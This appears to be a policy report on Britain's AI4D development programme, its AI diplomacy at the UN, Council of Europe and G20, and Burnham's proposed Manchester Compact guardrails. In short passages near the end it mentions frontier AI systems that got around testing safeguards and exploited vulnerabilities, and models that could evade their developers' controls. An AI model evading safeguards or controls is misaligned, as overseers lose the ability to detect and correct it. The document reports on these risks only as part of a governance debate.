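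The only figure in the table that directly concerns the public is the 1,100 people reached, and the products they used date from the first phase, before Britain joined. About 500 young Kenyans, for example, tried BESHTE, a chatbot that uses English, Swahili and Sheng (a local slang) to encourage HIV testing. The FCDO reports that they used it, but not whether more of them took a test.

The FCDO had rated the programme's delivery risks as moderate in its business case, and the reviewers kept that rating. They worried that donors might overwhelm the small number of African institutions able to manage large grants. They also warned that new Canadian rules could stop IDRC from funding researchers in Asia with links to certain foreign organisations.

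### Has it changed any laws?

AI4D researchers have helped governments write AI policy. The FCDO says they contributed to the AI strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda, South Africa and the African Union. Such advice can matter a great deal where a ministry has few AI specialists. However, a government can adopt a strategy without passing a law or enforcing anything.

To measure AI4D's effect on policy, the FCDO plans to count the African and Asian countries that improve their scores on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares how well countries protect people's rights as AI spreads. AI4D pays for the index, according to AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI*, and the Global Center on AI Governance, which produces it, also co-leads the Cape Town hub. This is awkward because the FCDO is relying on one of its grantees to assess work to which that grantee contributed.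 More than 150 researchers gathered and checked the evidence, and the centre planned to publish all of it, which should make bias easier to spot.

The second edition of the index appeared on 8 July 2026 and covered 135 countries, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. African Wireless Comms (2026) reported that national frameworks in the Global South covered an average of 4.7 of the index's topics, up from 2.5 in the first edition. But researchers found evidence in only 45 percent of cases that governments in these countries were putting active frameworks into practice. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reported that African countries had no legal framework for 79.5 percent of the indicators.

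Nigeria rose 42 places to 38th, the highest position in Africa, according to 360 Mozambique's *Nigeria Tops Africa in 2026 Global Responsible AI Index* (2026). It is reasonable to give AI4D a small part of the credit, since its researchers worked on Nigeria's strategy. It is hard to tell how large a part, because the Nigerian government has its own ambitions and the centre revised its method between the two editions, so a country could have moved up or down without changing its policies.

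### Testing whether the products work

The FCDO has since paid for stronger evidence. In October 2025 it helped launch the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact. It is contributing £1 million of the initiative's £2.75 million, according to the UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*. The other founding funders are IDRC and Community Jameel, a philanthropic organisation. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs the alliance with the research group IDinsight. J-PAL (2025) describes the alliance as part of a $7.5 million collaboration with Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

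J-PAL specialises in randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who gets a new service first, then compare those people with the rest to see whether the service made the difference. Through its Project AI Evidence fund, J-PAL chose four such trials and four smaller pilots in seven countries. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, health workers will use a handheld device and a machine learning model to look for people who may have had a heart attack without noticing. The researchers want to know whether more people then get a diagnosis and follow it up. In Kenya, another team is studying whether an AI tool that identifies overlooked skills helps people find work.

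J-PAL's *Leading on AI for Social Good* says that Google.org supported these first studies and that the FCDO and IDRC would help with later rounds, so the studies cannot be credited to British aid. One is in France and another in Italy, which are not eligible for aid. J-PAL planned to announce its second round of awards in May 2026, according to its *Project AI Evidence RFP*. J-PAL's *PAIE RFP Overview* (2025) sets a limit of $200,000 for a full trial, so the alliance's £2.75 million would fund fewer than twenty at that maximum.

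The first trials had no results by February 2026, when MIT News' *New J-PAL research and policy initiative to test and scale AI innovations* described them as work to come. That month J-PAL published a guide for governments that draws on earlier trials of AI and other technologies. MIT News gives one encouraging example from Brazil, where J-PAL researchers found that an AI tool giving pupils quick feedback on their writing narrowed the gap between public and private schools. Similar evidence on AI4D's own products would be much more useful than another count of laboratories.

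### Foreign money and technology companies

AI4D aims to let researchers in poorer countries set their own priorities, but it depends on foreign donors. USAID's closure showed how quickly a donor can leave. The FCDO and IDRC have tried to spread the risk by coordinating with other funders, including the German development ministry and the Gates Foundation, but several European governments have been cutting aid at the same time.

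The Global Center on AI Governance has worked with Google and Meta on research or training while comparing how governments protect people from AI. Researchers in this field have few other sources of money or computing power, and nothing suggests that the companies changed the centre's findings. These partnerships are still a conflict of interest that the centre has to manage, and core public funding such as AI4D's makes it easier to turn a company down.

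A more basic objection is that aid organisations should not use some of this technology yet. An article from the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) gives ten reasons to avoid generative AI in development and humanitarian work, and urges politicians to wait until researchers have found remedies for its harms. AI4D funds research into such remedies, but it also pays for chatbots that give health advice. Waiting can also do harm where clinics are short of staff. The sensible course is to test such tools carefully before expanding them.

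### Small sums and shrinking aid

AI4D's budget is tiny by the standards of the AI industry. Training one frontier model can cost more than the FCDO will spend on the programme in five years, and the British money has to cover dozens of countries. It could not give African universities as much computing power as a large company has.

The lack of computing power is a problem for anyone who wants to build African language models without renting foreign machines, but it matters less for much of what AI4D does. South African researchers in one of its health networks built air quality sensors for about $100 each, installed the first 30 around Johannesburg and planned 120 more. A dataset of Ghanaian accents is also cheap to make, and large companies have had little commercial reason to make one.

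The cuts to British aid are a more immediate threat. The FCDO's programme budget for aid is due to fall from £9.3 billion in 2024/25 to £6.19 billion in 2027/28, according to Bond (2025), the network of British development charities. In July 2026 the FCDO published its plans for individual countries. Bond calculated in *FCDO annual report* (2026) that some African countries would lose up to 90 percent of their funding. The Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), the official watchdog, reported in *UK aid spending to 2029* that budgets for a group of countries, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, would drop to £5 million each by the third year.

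It is unclear what this means for AI4D. In *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide*, Vota (2026) found a single line for technology in the FCDO's plans, worth £70 million over three years. He could not tell whether AI4D's money comes from that line or from the research budget. He estimated that if it comes from the technology line, AI4D would use about half of that money and leave little for other digital work, such as connecting poor areas to the internet.

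The FCDO has not announced a cut to AI4D, and it has launched new AI projects since the government decided to reduce aid. Aid cuts could still weaken the programme indirectly. For instance, a pregnant woman may learn from PROMPTS that she needs urgent care, but she also needs a clinic with staff and medicines, which may be harder to find after cuts to health aid. There will also be less outside scrutiny, because the watchdog, ICAI, has 40 percent less to spend from April 2026, according to its *Annual report 2025-26* (2026).

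### The new research strategy

The best guide to AI4D's prospects is the UK government's *Global Research and Technology Development approach paper 2026* (2026), which the FCDO published in May. It sets out how the ministry will spend up to £1 billion on development research by 2030. *Global Research and Technology Development (GRTD)* (2026), from the FCDO-funded research programme Climate Compatible Growth, explains that this is existing research funding the ministry has gathered under one name.

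The strategy supports AI4D's aims but does not guarantee the programme a budget. The FCDO makes "inclusive AI and innovation ecosystems" a research priority and promises to invest in policy research, talent, data and computing, which closely match AI4D's work. The strategy mentions the programme only once, in a short account of Masakhane, an African languages hub that is developing AI resources for more than 40 languages, close to the 46 promised at Bletchley.

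The ministry also wants to move "from donor to investor", which means using small amounts of public money to attract more from others. That may suit a product such as PROMPTS, which charities or health services might pay to expand, but it suits university laboratories and policy hubs less well because they are unlikely to offer investors a return. AI4D will also have to compete with research on security and migration, which the FCDO plans to expand substantially.

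Some of the ministry's interest has already moved to using AI for scientific discovery. On 20 May 2026 the development minister, Jenny Chapman, announced the AI for Development Science Breakthroughs programme, which covers weather forecasting, new crops and drugs. The FCDO's *AI for Development Science Breakthroughs* describes three to five projects with "small, targeted catalytic funding". Chapman presented the programme as a collaboration with the technology department (Chapman, 2026, *Baroness Chapman's speech on transforming scientific discovery at the Global Partnerships Conference*).

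## What has Britain argued for at the UN, the summits and the G20?

Britain has taken positions on AI at the UN, in the Council of Europe, at the summits that followed Bletchley and in the G20. Until 2026 it mostly supported voluntary principles and shared research, and was wary of new treaties and institutions. In 2026 its ministers began to call for common global standards on frontier AI. The Prime Minister hopes the G20 will agree on them as the Manchester Compact in November 2027.

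### At the United Nations

Britain used its presidency of the UN Security Council in July 2023 to convene the Council's first meeting on AI. Cleverly, then Foreign Secretary, chaired the meeting and proposed that AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient. He meant that it should support freedom, respect the law and human rights, be safe by design and earn the public's trust. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further and supported a new UN body on AI. China wanted the UN to have the central role in governing AI, while Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing it at all. The Council adopted no resolution.

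Two months later the deputy prime minister spent most of Britain's annual speech to the General Assembly on AI. Dowden (2023), in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*, called AI "the biggest transformation the world has known". He argued that governments had to write rules while the technology was developing, not afterwards as they had with earlier inventions.

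The General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States drafted the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and Britain was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. China drafted the second, in July, on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure, and Britain joined the consensus. Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI. That December, Britain made another statement to the Security Council at a meeting on AI convened by the United States.

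Britain also joined the consensus that created two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can make rules. Member states agreed to set them up in September 2024 and settled the details in August 2025. The panel's forty experts summarise research on what AI can do and what risks it brings. Every member state can discuss such findings at the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

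This suited Britain, which wanted shared evidence but no UN regulator. UNifeed's *UNGA80 / UNITED KINGDOM* (2025) records Lammy, who had just left the Foreign Office and become Deputy Prime Minister, telling the General Assembly in September 2025 that only cooperation could set AI on the right course. The UN panel overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, but developing countries may trust the panel more because the General Assembly appoints it, while the report began with a British summit.

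### One treaty signed and one declaration refused

Britain has signed one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. Shabana Mahmood, then Justice Secretary, signed the convention for Britain on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Countries that join must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address risks from private companies, but can choose how. The convention does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

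The UK has signed the convention but must ratify it before these duties apply to Britain. It had not done so by mid-November 2026.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that about sixty countries, including France, China and India, endorsed. A British government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the statement but felt that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that Britain was following the United States.

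The Americans had a different objection. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris against paralysing AI with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Britain complained that the statement did too little about the dangers of AI. Many AI safety researchers thought so too, which makes Britain's explanation believable. Refusing to sign was still awkward for the country that had started the summits, and the fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that it could damage Britain's credibility on AI safety.

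A year later, at the Delhi summit in February 2026, Britain did sign the declaration. The United States and China were also among the nearly ninety countries and organisations that signed. Lammy and Narayan represented the government. The declaration was mainly about access to AI, economic growth and development, and its commitments were voluntary. It is hard to see how it answered Britain's complaint in Paris about national security. The obvious difference is that the United States was willing to sign this time, but that may not be why Britain did.

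### Autonomous weapons

Britain has for years opposed a new treaty on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It argues that international humanitarian law, which already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, applies to any weapon. It says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. It promises "context-appropriate human involvement", a standard that allows less human control over, say, a system that shoots down missiles than over one that attacks people.

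Critics of this position want specific prohibitions, because commanders and lawyers can disagree about how general rules apply to a machine's decisions. At the 2023 Security Council meeting, Guterres repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons operating without human control. That year Britain joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles based on existing law. In December it also voted for a General Assembly resolution, which passed by 152 votes to 4, asking Guterres to collect countries' views on autonomous weapons.

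Britain has been more willing than the United States or China to accept voluntary principles. At a conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, Britain was one of 35 countries, out of 85 present, that endorsed principles on responsible use, while the United States and China did not.

In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The forum decides by consensus, so Britain could have blocked the decision but did not. It can take part in the drafting without changing its position on a treaty, and will have to decide whether to accept one only if most other governments insist on a binding text.

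### The change of position in 2026

Yvette Cooper made the first strong public case for new international rules on AI in an essay for Chatham House in July 2026, her last month as Foreign Secretary. Her list of priorities four months earlier had no heading for AI. She argued that the world had reached agreement on nuclear weapons only after seeing their power, and could not wait for an "AI equivalent of Hiroshima". According to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*, she wanted both the United States and China to take part, and told the *Guardian* that AI would become the dominant foreign policy issue of the next two years.

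The nuclear comparison supports Cooper's case for acting early, but it also shows how long agreement can take. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after Hiroshima, and it works partly because inspectors can measure nuclear material. There is no equally simple way to measure what an AI company is doing. Cooper also expected Britain to get less help from the US, which she thought was giving up its role as a global referee. The Next Web suggested that the essay was partly a bid to keep her job under the next prime minister. She did not keep it, but Burnham took up the essay's main argument.

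Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He had told reporters beforehand that Britain could act as an "honest broker" because of its relationships with the United States, the European Union and China, and AISI's expertise, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. He also said that warnings from people who knew the technology had made him think again, though he did not want to be a "doom-monger".

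Other countries had already made a more specific proposal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published the day before Burnham's speech, pointed to capable AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. Wingate's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (2026) reported that Britain did not sign the call and was criticised for this at home.

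Critics in Burnham's own party included Darren Jones, a former Labour Cabinet minister, who called the signatories Britain's "natural allies". Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* quotes Jones as saying that the government would want to stay aligned with the United States partly because of AISI's special access to American models. He thought Britain could sign anyway and offer to negotiate with Washington over how to apply the proposal. Burnham replied in his speech that the G20 plan would bring together welcome initiatives such as Norway's. Jones had a good point, because Britain could hardly persuade the Americans to accept mandatory testing if it was unwilling to ask for it. Still, a country brokering an agreement does have some reason not to join one side early.

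The government has since issued a joint statement with Norway, one of the countries behind the call. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 12 November, covers international governance as well as computing power, defence and AI security.

### What would the Manchester Compact require?

Burnham named the plan and set out its four "guardrails" on 30 November 2026. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. AISI had told him the day before that companies were already speeding up development by using AI to build their next models, but that it was highly uncertain how far this would go.

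The guardrails below come from the Prime Minister's Office and from Burnham's explanation to MPs, which Byrne published.

| Guardrail | What it would require | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | How much AI research a company may hand over to AI, and who can order it to stop |
| Transparency | Developers tell governments and the public what they know about risks, and report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, who receives the report and by when |
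| Independent checks | Outside experts check that developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies | Who appoints the experts, what they may see and publish, and what follows if they find a problem |
| AI for good | Developers build AI for uses such as science and medicine and keep it from bad actors | Who counts as a bad actor, and whether developers may still release open-weight models |

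The transparency guardrail is probably the easiest to turn into a rule. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already includes a similar rule, which would require essential services to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours. A rule for AI would need a comparable deadline and a definition that covers cases where a model evades its developer's controls but causes no damage.

Independent checks depend on how much the companies let the experts see and report. Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that people in the AI companies, including Anthropic, were worried too and thought intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but it does not commit the companies to publishing such evidence. AISI could supply some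 of the experts, and Burnham has offered its help to other countries. But AISI tests models with the companies' consent, and the November announcement gave it no power to demand access.

The guardrail on human control is the most important and the least precise. A company could let AI do nearly all of its research, have a few employees approve the results, and still say that humans were in control. To prevent this, governments would have to decide how much those employees must understand, or limit how much work AI can do alone.

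Downing Street has not said whether the Compact would be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of technical standards. The G20 usually issues a leaders' declaration, which is not legally binding. Downing Street has also not explained how one country would check that another was complying. The third guardrail is about inspecting companies, and if the American or Chinese government distrusted the other, it would want to know who had inspected the other's companies and how honestly. The standards that AISI is due to publish before the Miami summit may fill some of these gaps.

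The timetable is another difficulty, because the Manchester summit is a year away. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before then. Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) pointed out that Burnham's plans had often changed quickly in his first four months as Prime Minister.

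### Washington, Beijing and the G20

The United States is the hardest country to persuade. In September a White House official said the United States would ask G20 members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Stan called the argument procedural, because Washington was trying to block bodies that might write rules, and was not proposing its own. Canada planned to argue for more attention to public trust and safety. Three weeks later, at the UN, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for what he called super intelligence.

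Burnham has left some room for compromise. He is proposing principles and standards rather than a new international body, so the Americans could in theory accept the Compact without abandoning their September position. He also took care to tell MPs that "guardrails" was President Trump's own phrase. Some American politicians want more. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* announced that 17 senators had urged Trump to seek a formal agreement with China on developing, testing and using frontier AI. But Maria Cantwell is the committee's senior Democrat, so Trump has little reason to follow her advice.

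China's government is more comfortable with international rules than the United States is, but prefers to make them in the UN, where developing countries have more influence. In July 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, with headquarters in Shanghai. The United States doesn't want an institution, so a compact without one would fall somewhere between the two countries' positions.

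China could object to the fourth guardrail. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors", but Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and China's representative defended open release at Bletchley. Chinese officials could easily read a limit on open models as an attempt to protect American companies. Britain would have to show that the limit depended on what a model could do, whichever country it came from.

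As Chatham House argued, the plan needs both powers. The G20 works by consensus, so either could block it. In theory the other members could go ahead alone, as they did in November 2025, when leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg while the United States boycotted the summit. For frontier AI, an agreement without the United States would be worth much less, because the most advanced developers are American. Governments could still use its wording in their own laws, which Stan considers the main effect of G20 texts.

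The G20 leaders had not yet met in Miami by 5 December 2026. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026) gives the dates as 14 and 15 December and lists "supporting super intelligence" among the themes on its cover. Members were still arguing over the final declaration on 4 December, when Bazanov and Kostina (2026) reported in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* that the main dispute was over American demands to rewrite world trade rules. A bad quarrel over tariffs would make it harder for Britain to build agreement on other subjects, including AI.

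The most useful event for Britain at the Miami summit may be a meeting between Trump and Xi, which Britain does not control. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said the United States had stripped down the agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for that meeting. If Trump and Xi agreed even on something small, such as telling each other about serious AI incidents, Burnham could base the second guardrail on it. Otherwise, the United States and China, the two countries Burnham most needs, will still be far apart when he starts his G20 presidency.

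### Rules abroad but not at home

Critics also object that Britain asks other countries to accept rules it has not made for itself. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By December 2026 the government had not published an AI bill or a timetable for one. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called British law on AI "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. The committee said the law allowed AI developers to push responsibility on to the businesses that use AI.

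In its response to the committee on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators. Ten days later, Burnham told MPs that countries should agree common principles before passing national laws. Officials have also threatened AI companies with legislation if they do not give Britain full visibility of new models, according to Hits Radio.

Narayan offered a weaker defence at the Labour conference. He said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said this overstated the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on their material without a licence,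 but this is not a ban. Copyright law also does nothing to control models trained abroad and sold in Britain.

Burnham's argument is better. The leading developers are mostly American, and a British law could not stop them from building a dangerous system in California. A strict law might also make developers less willing to give AISI early access. But the government could still require companies to report serious incidents in Britain, or give AISI a legal right to test models before their release there. Either would let Burnham show other G20 members a working version of one of his guardrails. Waiting for international agreement makes most sense for limits on AI research itself, where one country acting alone would change very little.
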